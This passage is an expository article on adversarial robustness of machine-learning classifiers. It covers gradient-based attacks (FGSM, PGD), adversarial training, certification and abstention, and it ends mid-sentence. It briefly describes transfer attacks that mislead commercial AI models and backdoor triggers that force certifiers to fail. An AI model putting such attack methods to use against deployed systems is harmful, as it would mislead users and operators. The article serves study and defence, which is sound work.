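# Robustness to every input perturbation: what it demands of a model and when it can be met

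## Perturbations, classifiers and worst-case error

The robustness of a machine-learning model is how well its answers stay correct when its inputs change. The subject developed around image classifiers, after researchers reported in 2013 that a change too slight to notice could cause a classifier to mislabel an image it had labeled correctly. Cameras and file compression introduce small changes by accident, while an adversary can search for the most harmful change. Most of the theory deals with the adversary, because a model that withstands the worst change of a given size also withstands every accidental change of that size.

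A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers as input and returns one label from a fixed set. For example, an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is a list of 28 × 28 = 784 brightness values between 0 and 1, which makes it a point in 784-dimensional space. Neural networks usually compute a score for every label and return the label with the highest score. This divides the input space into one region for each label, though a region may consist of many separate pieces. A decision boundary is a surface where two labels tie for the top score, and a change to the input changes the predicted label when it moves the point across a boundary.

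A norm measures the size of such a change, or perturbation. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest amount by which any single coordinate moves. The changes of ℓ∞ size at most ε form a cube around the input, so every pixel can become lighter or darker by up to ε at the same time. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinate changes, and the changes of ℓ2 size at most ε form a round ball. An attacker limited in ℓ2 norm can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. The two shapes differ greatly in high dimension. For an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, a corner of the cube is √784 = 28 times as far from the centre as the middle of a face.

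*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) uses a more general notation that covers both shapes. It assigns each input x a perturbation set U(x), which contains every altered version of x that the adversary may substitute for it. U(x) can be a cube, a ball, a list of rotated copies of a picture, or a list of rewordings of a sentence. An adversarial example is a member of U(x) on which the classifier gives the wrong answer.

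### The discovery, and a linear explanation

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Given an image and a wrong label, they searched for the smallest change in ℓ2 norm that makes the network return that label while every pixel stays within its legal range. They could solve this optimisation problem only approximately, but for every network and every sample they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made MNIST digits nearly unreadable to a person, but the classifier still got 51 percent of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

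The changes made for one network also caused errors in others. When the team enlarged the adversarial changes for one MNIST network to a standard deviation of 0.1, a second network, trained on entirely different images, misclassified 43 percent of the altered images. Random noise of the same size caused an error rate under 3 percent. Attackers can still exploit this transfer. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) computed slight image changes against publicly available models and used them to mislead commercial systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

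Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that even a linear model is vulnerable to such small changes if its input has enough coordinates. This countered an early guess that the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks was to blame.

Suppose a classifier gives each of an input's 1,000 coordinates a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1. Its score is the sum of every coordinate times its weight, and the sign of the score decides the label. An input scores 5, and an adversary moves every coordinate by ε, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. The score falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1,000 × 0.1 = 100. At ε = 0.05 the score reaches zero. At ε = 0.06 it falls by 6, to −1, and the label changes, although each coordinate contributes only 0.006 to the fall.

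Random changes of the same size barely change the score here. If each coordinate moves up or down by 0.06 with equal probability, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by 0.06 × 0.1 × √1,000, or about 0.19. Goodfellow and colleagues note that, in general, with n coordinates and weights of average size m, an adversary can move the score by εmn, which grows with n while the ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε. With ten coordinates instead of 1,000, and the same score of 5, the adversary would have to move each coordinate by 5.

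Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues held that they are close to linear over short distances, because designers choose components that are easy to train. If that is right, one calculation is enough for an attack. Training already relies on a loss, a number that is large when the model's answer is bad. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives the rate at which the loss rises as each coordinate moves. The fast gradient sign method moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

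x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)),

where θ stands for the model's weights and y for the correct label. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, this single step made one network misclassify 89.4 percent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. That so crude a method works so well is good evidence that near-linearity is enough to cause the trouble. It does not rule out other causes.

The figure of 100 in the worked example is a Lipschitz constant, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. The constant depends on the norm used to measure the input change. For the same linear score, it is 100 in ℓ∞ and about 3.2 (0.1 × √1,000) in ℓ2. A small constant makes robustness easier to guarantee. If the top score leads each rival by more than L × ε, where L is the Lipschitz constant of that lead, no change within the budget ε can alter the answer.

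Multiplying the bounds for a deep network's layers gives a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Szegedy and colleagues calculated bounds for eight layers of AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, and they ranged from 2.75 to 11. Their product is roughly 790,000, far too large to guarantee anything useful. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that a small bound would rule out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that they exist.

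### An average with a worst case inside it

Ordinary machine learning judges a classifier f by its standard risk, the probability that it errs on an input drawn at random from the data distribution. Robust risk is the probability that a random input has at least one allowed change on which the classifier errs:

standard risk = P[ f(x) ≠ y ]

robust risk = P[ f(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x) ]

If U(x) contains only x, the two risks are equal. If it also contains other points, robust risk is the same or higher.

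Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under every allowed change. Suppose a classifier labels 9,500 of 10,000 unchanged test images correctly, but some allowed change produces a wrong label for 4,000 of those 9,500. Its clean accuracy is 95 percent and its robust accuracy is 55 percent. An image x counts as an error in robust accuracy if the classifier mislabels even one point in U(x).

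Robust risk takes the worst case over changes to each input, then averages over inputs. An image that turns up once in a million draws therefore adds at most one millionth to the robust risk, and a region of the input space where data never fall adds nothing, however badly the classifier behaves there. Zhao (2026) likewise notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, that low robust risk means stable predictions around typical data, but not necessarily throughout the space. Whole-model robustness is a much stronger demand because it takes the worst case over inputs as well, so one failure at one input, however unlikely, is enough for a model not to meet it.

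### Training against the worst case

Goodfellow and colleagues also tried training on the attacks. They gave equal weight to the loss on clean digits and the loss on digits altered by the fast gradient sign method, and they recomputed the alterations as the model changed. For the same kind of network, this reduced the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4 percent to 17.9 percent. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86 and 91 percent, as one would expect if random changes mostly cancel out.

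Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this remedy into a general problem with two nested parts:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over allowed changes δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximisation attacks the current model, and the outer minimisation trains it. In two dimensions, the data might be two groups of points separated by a straight line, with a small square of allowed perturbations around each point. Some squares straddle the line, and the parts on the wrong side contain adversarial examples. Training has to bend the line until it passes between the squares.

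Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. PGD starts at a random point in the cube around the input, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves any coordinate that has left the cube back to its edge, and repeats. The training algorithm then updates the weights on the altered input. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they trained with seven steps of size 2 within a budget of 8, on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. The resulting network's accuracy was 87.3 percent on clean images, 56.1 percent against the one-step attack and 45.8 percent against a 20-step attack.

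If the true inner maximum, the largest loss any allowed change can cause, is small at an input, no allowed change can fool the model there. But PGD may find only a local maximum, with a higher loss elsewhere. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly. This suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not find much higher losses, but they acknowledged that it doesn't rule out an isolated, higher maximum that none of the runs reached.

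### Attacks and certificates

A model's accuracy under an attack is therefore an upper bound on its robust accuracy, and the bound falls as the attack gets stronger. With a budget of 0.3, the same MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues scored 95.6 percent against the one-step attack, 93.2 percent against 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3 percent against 100 steps with 20 restarts. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of how researchers run PGD tests, Mądry and colleagues' work popularised "robust accuracy" as a term for accuracy under a fixed PGD attack. Many published figures under that name are upper bounds of this kind.

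Accuracy under known attacks is only a ceiling on a model's robust accuracy, and it can be far too high. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year and found that seven seemed strong because an attacker could not use their gradients. Some defences, for example, first pass the image through a cleaning step that has no usable gradient. The cleaned image is almost the same as the original, so the attacker can run the step as normal and ignore it when computing the gradient. The researchers used techniques like this to break six of the seven defences completely and one partially. Because a single working attack refutes a claim of robustness, a defender can establish the claim only by excluding every possible attack.

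The effect can also arise without any special defence. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) points out that multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant changes none of its answers, but can push the computed probability of the top label so close to 1 that the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. On one CIFAR-10 model with this fault, an attack using the usual loss left accuracy at 79.67 percent, while a combination of attacks reduced it to 40.22 percent.

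A certificate is a proof that no point in U(x) changes the answer at x, so it does not depend on anyone's skill at searching for such a point. The Lipschitz argument above yields one. Other methods compute a set that contains every output the network could produce over U(x), then check that the correct label scores highest throughout that set. Attacks can overestimate robustness, but certificates can underestimate it, because a loose estimate of the outputs may prove nothing about a robust model. The share of test inputs with a certificate is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. The two bounds can be close. For one MNIST model that Croce and Hein tested, robust accuracy was at least 93.32 percent by proof and at most 93.96 percent by attack, which leaves 64 of the 10,000 test digits undecided. The model's developers had reported 96.38 percent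 from their own attack.

That ceiling of 93.96 percent came from AutoAttack, the suite that Croce and Hein introduced to make evaluations comparable. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as lost if any of them succeeds:

- two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the usual loss and one with a loss that rescaling the scores does not affect
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer
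- Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses no gradients

Using a mixture of attacks matters because one attack can fail where another succeeds. On one CIFAR-10 model, FAB found no adversarial examples, so accuracy stayed at its clean value of 79.28 percent, while Square Attack cut it to 20.44 percent. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one of 49 published models. The difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them, and one MNIST model fell from a reported 64.25 percent to zero.

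AutoAttack remains the standard tool of RobustBench, the field's reference leaderboard (*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, 2026). *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 models there for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 alone, each listed with its clean accuracy and its accuracy under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein rightly offered AutoAttack as a minimal test, because a model's accuracy under it is only an upper bound on its accuracy under worst-case perturbations. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried to design attacks against them. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can fully automate a strong test.

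### Why controllers raised the demand

An estimated error rate may be enough for a photo-sorting program, but engineers who put neural networks in control of aircraft and cars have to satisfy certifiers, and a vehicle can run into situations that no test set contains. In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing. A prototype used 45 small networks with 300 internal units each. Their solver, Reluplex, takes a network and a property and returns either a proof that the property holds or an input that violates it.

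Katz and colleagues first defined robustness at a point, meaning that no change up to a given size alters the network's answer at one chosen input. They saw two difficulties with this definition. Someone has to decide how much change each input should tolerate, since an input near a legitimate boundary between two answers cannot tolerate much. A proof at one point also may not hold at others, and the input space has infinitely many points. In a trial on one of the ACAS Xu networks, they took five arbitrary inputs and asked whether changes of up to 0.018 could move any of the network's confidence scores by 0.01 or more. The solver proved that no such change could do so at three of the inputs and found violations at the other two. Because of the two difficulties, Katz and colleagues also defined a condition on every pair of neighbouring inputs in a region, which could be the entire input space.

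## Why no useful classifier keeps its answer under every small change

The simplest whole-model condition would require any two points in the input space within ε of each other to get the same label. Only a classifier that gives every input the same label can meet it. Researchers who verify networks treat this as common knowledge and usually explain it using the decision boundary. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, point out that two inputs on either side of a boundary can be arbitrarily close and still have different labels. A proof by small steps is more general because it also covers inputs such as text, and it shows which assumptions one would have to drop to avoid the conclusion.

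### A proof in small steps

The argument has two premises:

1. A sequence of changes, each of size at most ε, leads from any input to any other.
2. No change of size at most ε alters the label, whatever the input.

Take any two inputs, a and b. By the first premise, there are inputs x₀, x₁, …, xₙ that start at a and end at b, each at most ε from the next. By the second, f(x₀) = f(x₁) = … = f(xₙ), so f(a) = f(b). Since a and b could be any inputs, f gives every input the same label.

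The chains can be short. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, four steps can turn any MNIST image into any other, because no pixel has to change by more than 1 in total. For CIFAR-10 photographs and a budget of 8/255, 32 steps are always enough. If a classifier labels the first picture a cat and the last a dog, its answer changes at some step, so it is not robust at the image just before the change. The same argument applies to a neural network, a lookup table, or a person sorting pictures.

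The proof also holds for discrete inputs such as texts, where the usual explanation by decision boundaries does not apply because no two different texts are arbitrarily close. Suppose each step inserts, deletes or replaces one word. Five steps turn "Your parcel arrives on Tuesday" into "Send money now", with three replacements and two deletions. A spam filter that passes the first message and blocks the second must change its answer on at least one of those steps.

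This argument has the same form as the ancient paradox of the heap, whose second premise, that removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, looks like a fact. For a classifier, the second premise is a requirement that an engineer has chosen to impose, so the conclusion is not a paradox and shows only that the requirement is too strong.

The proof also doesn't show where along a chain the label changes. The change may happen at a blend of two photographs that no camera would produce, in which case the robust risk could still be zero. So the proof doesn't explain why attacks on ordinary photographs succeed.

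### A constant answer or a correct one

The second premise requires the answer to stay the same. Someone who asks for robustness may instead want it to stay right, and the two come apart when a change alters the truth. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in the literature by what each compares with the classifier's answer on the altered input. Write c for the true labelling, x for the original input and z for the altered one:

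| Definition | The altered input z is a failure if | Zero risk under unlimited changes requires |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(z) ≠ f(x) | a constant classifier |
| Corrupted instance | f(z) ≠ c(x) | a constant classifier and a constant truth |
| Error region | f(z) ≠ c(z) | no error anywhere in the domain |

Most experiments measure robust risk using the corrupted-instance definition, comparing the classifier's answer on z with the label of the original input. The three definitions agree if the classifier is right on every original input and no allowed change alters the true label. Both assumptions are natural for faint changes to a photograph that the classifier already gets right, but they do not always hold.

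Diochnos and colleagues worked out how far the definitions can differ when inputs are strings of random bits and the true label is 1 if certain bits are all 1. Suppose ten bits matter and the classifier has learned the rule exactly. By their formula, an adversary who may flip three bits can change the classifier's answer on 17 percent of inputs. With five flips the figure is 62 percent, and with ten it is 100 percent, the highest possible prediction-change risk, even though the classifier is perfect. Its error-region risk is zero for any number of flips, because the true label changes whenever the classifier's answer does.

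Suppose the classifier has learned only nine of the ten bits. It errs when those nine are 1 and the tenth is 0, which happens for one in 1,024 random inputs. Ten flips are enough to turn any input into one that the classifier gets wrong, so the error-region risk is 100 percent when ten flips are allowed.

If changes can be of any size, a classifier that must keep its answer under all of them has to be constant. One that must instead give the correct answer after every change can make no errors. When correctness is required on every input in the domain, the classifier must be right everywhere however small the allowed changes are, because each input counts as an allowed version of itself. A program that checks whether a number exceeds 0.5 can meet this requirement. For photographs, the requirement is hard even to state, because most arrays of pixels show nothing and have no true label.

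Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default, and it matches what people usually mean by a mistake. But it is hard to apply in practice because the evaluator has to know the true label of every altered input. In image experiments, evaluators assume that the label has not changed.

### Domains in separate pieces

The first premise fails if the domain has gaps that no allowed change can cross. Two inputs are linked if one is an allowed version of the other, and a group consists of all inputs connected by a chain of links. A classifier that keeps its answer under every allowed change must give every input in a group the same label, but it can give different groups different labels.

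Some data come in groups of this kind. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) uses a notion of similarity in which numerical features may move by up to ε while categorical features stay fixed. Under strict constancy, a loan model with that notion could base its answer on employment status but not on income, because small steps link every income to every other. The gaps between groups help only if the fixed features contain the information that matters.

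The groups also show that one published version of the impossibility is too broad. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) states that no non-trivial classifier keeps its answer on all inputs under any non-trivial perturbation. But one of the perturbations it studies blackens a 3 × 3 square in the middle of an image. A classifier that ignores those nine pixels keeps its answer under this perturbation and can still be useful, because the perturbation links only images that agree everywhere else.

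Another way to open gaps is to require robustness only at inputs that occur. Suppose the inputs are numbers, and only those from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.7 to 1 occur. With a boundary at 0.5 and a budget of ε = 0.1, no input that occurs can reach the boundary. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that, in general, if a classifier is robust at two points and gives them different labels, the points must be more than 2ε apart. Otherwise, their midpoint would lie within ε of both and would need both labels. Finding out whether real classes are that far apart requires measurement.

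A proof about "inputs that occur" needs a formal description of those inputs. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen note that meaningful images generally have no such description, so their condition also covers meaningless noise. In addition, an attacker who can submit any file does not have to start from a typical one.

### Graded outputs and confidence thresholds

The second premise can also give way. Katz and colleagues replaced "the same label" with "nearly the same confidence". Their whole-model condition has two parameters, a budget ε and a tolerance t (they write δ for the budget and ε for the tolerance):

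for all x₁, x₂ in the region with ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ε, and for every label, the two confidences differ by less than t.

A tolerance allows an input near a boundary to get a similar answer instead of an identical one. Small differences can add up along a chain of inputs, so the proof no longer shows that the output must be constant, but it still sets a minimum for the tolerance.

Suppose the inputs are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the model's confidence that a number is "high" rises from 0 at the left end to 1 at the right. Ten steps of 0.1 cross the interval. The ten changes in confidence must add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.1 or more. A confidence equal to the input spreads the rise evenly and meets the condition for every tolerance above 0.1, and no model with the same confidence at the two ends can do better. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, four steps are enough to get from any image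 to any other, so if one image gets a confidence of 0 for some label and another gets 1, the tolerance has to exceed a quarter.

Labels can still flip under this condition. Moving from 0.48 to 0.52 changes the answer from "low" to "high" but changes the confidence by only 0.04. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen therefore object that such conditions do not capture what one wants from a classifier. The condition does prevent a flip when the top label leads every rival by at least 2t, because any allowed change lowers the top confidence by less than t and raises a rival's by less than t. It is much harder to check than robustness at a point, but it is still used. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) takes a two-parameter version over a box of inputs as its main target.

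Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen define robustness as keeping the same answer wherever the top score exceeds the next by a given margin, and they search for the smallest margin at which a classifier meets this definition. On the interval, with scores x for "high" and 1 − x for "low" and a budget of 0.1, that margin is 0.2. For an input above 0.6, the top score leads by more than 0.2, and a change of at most 0.1 cannot move the input to the boundary.

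Athavale and colleagues compare two conditions of this type. The asymmetric one requires that no allowed change to a confidently classified input alter its label. The symmetric one rules out only changes from one confident answer to another. Suppose the confidence threshold is 80 percent, and a classifier is 95 percent sure that a picture shows a dog, but altering a few pixels makes it 60 percent sure of a cat. This violates the asymmetric condition but not the symmetric one. The rationale is that a careful user would have discarded the second answer anyway. On the interval, the asymmetric condition requires a threshold of 0.6 and the symmetric one only 0.55.

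A model that is never confident meets both conditions but is useless. A confidence threshold therefore means little unless we also know the share of inputs on which the model's confidence exceeds it.

### Abstaining near the boundary

Discarding unsure answers amounts to letting the model abstain. Leino and colleagues represent abstention with an extra output, ⊥. They call a model F robust over the whole input space if, for every pair of inputs within ε of each other, F gives both the same label or gives ⊥ to at least one.

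The proof by small steps fails here because compatibility is not transitive. "Low" and "high" are both compatible with abstention (⊥) but not with each other. A chain of small steps can therefore lead from one label to the other, as long as it passes through a region of abstention too wide to cross in one step.

On the interval with a boundary at 0.5, a model that abstains on inputs from 0.45 to 0.55 is robust in this sense for a budget of 0.1. Any number it labels low is below 0.45 and any number it labels high is above 0.55, so the two are always more than 0.1 apart.

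How often the model abstains depends on where the inputs fall. If they are spread evenly over the interval, it abstains on 10 percent of them. If one input in a thousand falls in the band, it abstains on 0.1 percent, and if all the inputs lie below 0.3 or above 0.7, it never abstains. In the worst case, every input falls in the band and the model never answers. Leino and colleagues accept that a model that always abstains trivially meets their definition. They hope that training can push the band into parts of the space where data do not occur.

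### Building the band into a network

The construction of Leino and colleagues uses Lipschitz constants. Let fᵢ(x) be the network's score for label i, let Kᵢ be an upper bound on how fast that score can change anywhere in the input space, and let j be the label with the top score at x. The extra output gets the score

f⊥(x) = the largest value, over all labels i other than j, of fᵢ(x) + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ) ε.

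This is the largest sum, among labels other than the top label j, of a label's score and the most it could gain on j within a distance of ε. The model answers j only if fⱼ(x) is higher than this sum.

Theorem 1 states that whenever the model answers, the original network is robust at that point within a budget of ε. This is the Lipschitz certificate described earlier, with Kᵢ + Kⱼ bounding how fast the lead can shrink.

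Theorem 2 shows that a model built with ε/2 is robust everywhere for a budget of ε, in the sense that allows abstention. Suppose the model answers at two points no more than ε apart. Their midpoint lies within ε/2 of each, so by Theorem 1 the original network gives the midpoint the same label as each point. The two answers therefore agree.

With scores x and 1 − x on the interval, both Lipschitz constants are 1. If the model is built with ε/2 = 0.05, it answers "high" only when x > (1 − x) + 0.1, which means x > 0.55. By symmetry, it answers "low" only when x < 0.45, which gives the same band as before.

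Adding the two constants can make the model abstain more than necessary. Scores of 11x and 9x + 1 produce the same labels as x and 1 − x, but the constants are now 11 and 9, so the lead would have to exceed 20 × 0.05 = 1. It never does on this interval, so the model would always abstain. But the lead is 2x − 1, which changes at a rate of only 2, and bounding that rate directly restores the abstention band from 0.45 to 0.55. Leino and colleagues prove Theorem 1 for this tighter variant too, and *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) uses bounds of the same kind in a certifier that is itself machine-checked. Because the bound holds everywhere, that certifier can decide from the network's scores alone.

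A network can be steep in one region and nearly flat around the data, so a single bound for the whole space may certify fewer points than local bounds would. Theorem 3 shows that a different classifier can avoid this loss. If a two-label classifier can certify a finite set of points with separate Lipschitz bounds, one for the neighbourhood of each point, then some other classifier gives those points the same labels and certifies them all with one bound for the whole space. The proof constructs this classifier by drawing a boundary halfway between points with different labels, which are more than 2ε apart. Its score is the distance to that boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This score has slope 1 everywhere, and each point lies more than ε from the boundary.

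The theorem shows only that such a classifier exists, and Leino and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find it. The theorem also applies only to a finite set of points fixed in advance, so it guarantees nothing about later inputs.

They trained the network with ⊥ as a label that is never correct, which penalises it both for wrong answers and for answers it cannot certify. To bound the Lipschitz constants, they multiplied the bounds for the separate layers. This method had given bounds too large to be useful for AlexNet, but here the bound stayed small because the network was trained against it. On CIFAR-10 it was 15.8, several orders of magnitude below the bound for a network trained in the usual way, and an optimisation search showed that the true constant was at least 11.0.

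The 2021 results set a record for certificates that hold with certainty. On CIFAR-10, the network labelled 77.0 percent of clean test images correctly and certified 58.4 percent as both correct and robust to ℓ2 changes of up to 36/255. Two earlier certified methods reached 50.9 and 51.3 percent. Randomized smoothing, whose certificates hold only with high probability, reached 64.2 percent but took more than ten hours to process the test set, compared with under half a second for the new network.

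Those figures also show roughly how much accuracy abstention can lose outside a toy example. The drop from 77.0 to 58.4 percent means that the model abstained on 18.6 percent of the test images even though the underlying network had labelled them correctly. This happened with a small budget, since an ℓ2 size of 36/255 is equivalent to changing only one colour value of one pixel by 36 brightness levels. On MNIST, the loss was 3.3 points with a budget of 0.3, from 99.0 to 95.7 percent, and 34.2 points with a budget of 1.58.

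### What abstention gains, and how an adversary can exploit it

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that, if one ignores computing time, letting a model detect altered inputs and decline to answer at most doubles the perturbation budget it can withstand.

Suppose a model that can abstain is correct on an original input x and, for every change of up to ε, is either correct or abstains. One can turn it into a classifier that always answers. Given an altered input within ε/2 of x, the new classifier returns the model's answer if there is one. Otherwise, it searches within ε/2 of the altered input for any point where the model does answer, and returns that label. The search must succeed because x is such a point. Any point it finds lies within ε of x, so the label is correct. The new classifier is therefore robust to changes of up to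 ε/2, though the search is usually too slow to run.

Tramèr used this as a plausibility test. A claim of 90 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with abstention implies that a classifier can reach 90 percent at 4/255 without abstention, but the best known classifier reached about 79 percent at 4/255. Of 14 published detection defences, 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. The test assumes that extra computing time alone would not have produced such classifiers. Tramèr defends this assumption with evidence that data limits robustness more than computation does. Later attacks broke many of the 12 defences, which gives the test some support.

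A more basic objection is that the adversary can try to make the classifier abstain. On the interval, with evenly spread inputs and no abstention, an adversary can change the answer on the 20 percent of inputs between 0.4 and 0.6. With an abstention band from 0.45 to 0.55, the adversary can no longer turn one answer into the other. But the 10 percent of inputs in the band already get no answer, and the adversary can push in another 20 percent, from 0.35 to 0.45 and from 0.55 to 0.65, so 30 percent of inputs can end up without an answer.

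Real detectors can be far worse. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, 2023) examined an earlier method on MNIST that abstained on only 1.82 percent of clean digits. It scored 75.50 percent against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.4, on a measure that doesn't penalise abstaining on an altered image. For 99.30 percent of the test digits, a change of 0.02 or less was enough to make it abstain. If a car's sign reader abstained on a speed limit sign after such a small change, a person might have to take over.

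Chen and colleagues therefore count abstention as an error when the change is no larger than αε. The model abstains within δε of the boundary, and α and δ are both between 0 and 1. They prove that, for two labels, the error rate is then at most the plain classifier's robust risk at a budget of (α + δ)ε or (1 − δ)ε, whichever is larger. With δ = ½ and α = 0, that budget is ε/2, the same factor of two that Tramèr found. If every abstention counts, α is 1 and, with δ still ½, the budget rises to 1.5ε, which is worse than having no band. This matches the interval example, where only inputs more than 0.15 from the boundary are safe from both wrong answers and abstentions. Chen and colleagues also show that no other placement of the band can beat the bound in the worst case.

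Security researchers treat forcing a model to abstain as an attack in itself. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) describes tampering with training so that a hidden trigger in the input makes certification fail. The certificates stay valid, but the system's fallback, which may be a human operator with limited time, has to handle the inputs that fail. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026), which describes a monitor for industrial maintenance, lists forced escalation to a human as a second goal for attackers.

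*When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) offers a partial reply. It models people who alter their inputs to get a favourable decision, and shows that if the decision-maker chooses optimally when to abstain, having the option never leaves it worse off, however large the penalty for abstaining. This holds because the decision-maker can choose never to abstain, so the result doesn't show that any particular abstention band is helpful. In a moving car with nobody ready to take the wheel, never abstaining may be the best choice.

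## Which changes ought to leave the answer alone

Every condition so far refers to the perturbation set U(x), whether it requires a constant answer or a correct one. A claim that a model is robust therefore means nothing until someone states what U(x) contains, which is why Zhao makes the norm and the budget part of the definition. Ideally, U(x) would contain exactly the changes that shouldn't affect the answer, but no simple set comes close to this.

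A network trained for one perturbation budget can fail at a larger one. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, trained MNIST networks with PGD at several ℓ∞ budgets. The network trained at 0.3 gave the original label for 92 percent of digits under attacks of size 0.3, but for 7 percent at 0.4. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes similar losses on CIFAR-10 and tries to reduce them with a single network that takes the expected budget as a setting.

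The kind of attack also matters. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) compares PGD with MalGuise, an attack that uses tree search to get malicious programs past a detector. Training against MalGuise gave no robustness to PGD, and training against PGD, even with a budget four times as large, did not reliably help against MalGuise. The paper concludes that robustness is a property of a model and a threat together.

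### What a norm ball leaves out and lets in

Moving a handwritten digit one pixel to the left doesn't change how a person reads it, but it turns some black pixels white and some white pixels black along the edges of the strokes. The ℓ∞ distance between the two images can therefore be as large as 1, far above a limit of 0.3. Small rotations and new backgrounds usually exceed that limit too, and pixel distance doesn't apply to reworded sentences.

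A ball can also contain changes that alter what an image shows. Tramèr and colleagues took a photograph of a goldfinch from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and replaced the bird with a pineapple. The change had an ℓ2 size of 19. Random noise of the same size, spread over the whole picture, was imperceptible. In another example, changing 20 pixels turned an MNIST 3 into a 5.

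Adjusting the budget cannot fix this. Each of the 20 pixels moves by at most 1, so the change from 3 to 5 has an ℓ2 size of at most √20, or about 4.5. Moving all 784 pixels of the original 3 by 0.2 towards grey reduces its contrast but leaves it easy to read, and that change has an ℓ2 size of 0.2 × 28 = 5.6. Any ball around the original 3 that includes the faded 3 also includes the 5, so a model that is constant over the ball must label the 5 as a 3. A ball small enough to exclude the 5 also excludes the faded 3, so the model may fail on it.

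Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a perfect alternative to ℓ2 distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. They call a distance aligned if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. With an aligned distance, one could classify every input correctly by storing one example of each class and giving each new input the label of the nearest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier yields an aligned distance, which is 0 between inputs with the same label and 1 otherwise. The proof applies only to distances that are right everywhere, so it does not rule out modest sets of changes that are all harmless but omit most harmless changes.

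Some researchers build the set of allowed changes from natural variation instead. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses a generator that alters the weather, contrast or background colour of a picture, and trains a classifier on the worst variants. This covers changes too large to fit in a small norm ball. But the method depends on the assumption that the generator never alters the true label, just as norm-ball methods depend on the assumption that small changes never do.

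### Too sensitive or too invariant

A model is too sensitive if its answer changes when the true label has not, as with the faded 3, and too invariant if its answer stays the same when the true label has changed, as with the 3 that became a 5. Adversarial training penalises excess sensitivity, but it also rewards excess invariance if the perturbation budget is too large.

Tramèr and colleagues measured the second kind of failure on 100 MNIST test digits. For each one, a program searched the training set for an image of a different digit that lay close to it after a small rotation, shift or resizing. The program then moved the original towards that image as far as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in a pixel editor. Forty people labelled the altered digits, mixed with ordinary ones, and an alteration succeeded if at least 70 percent of them gave it the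 same new label.

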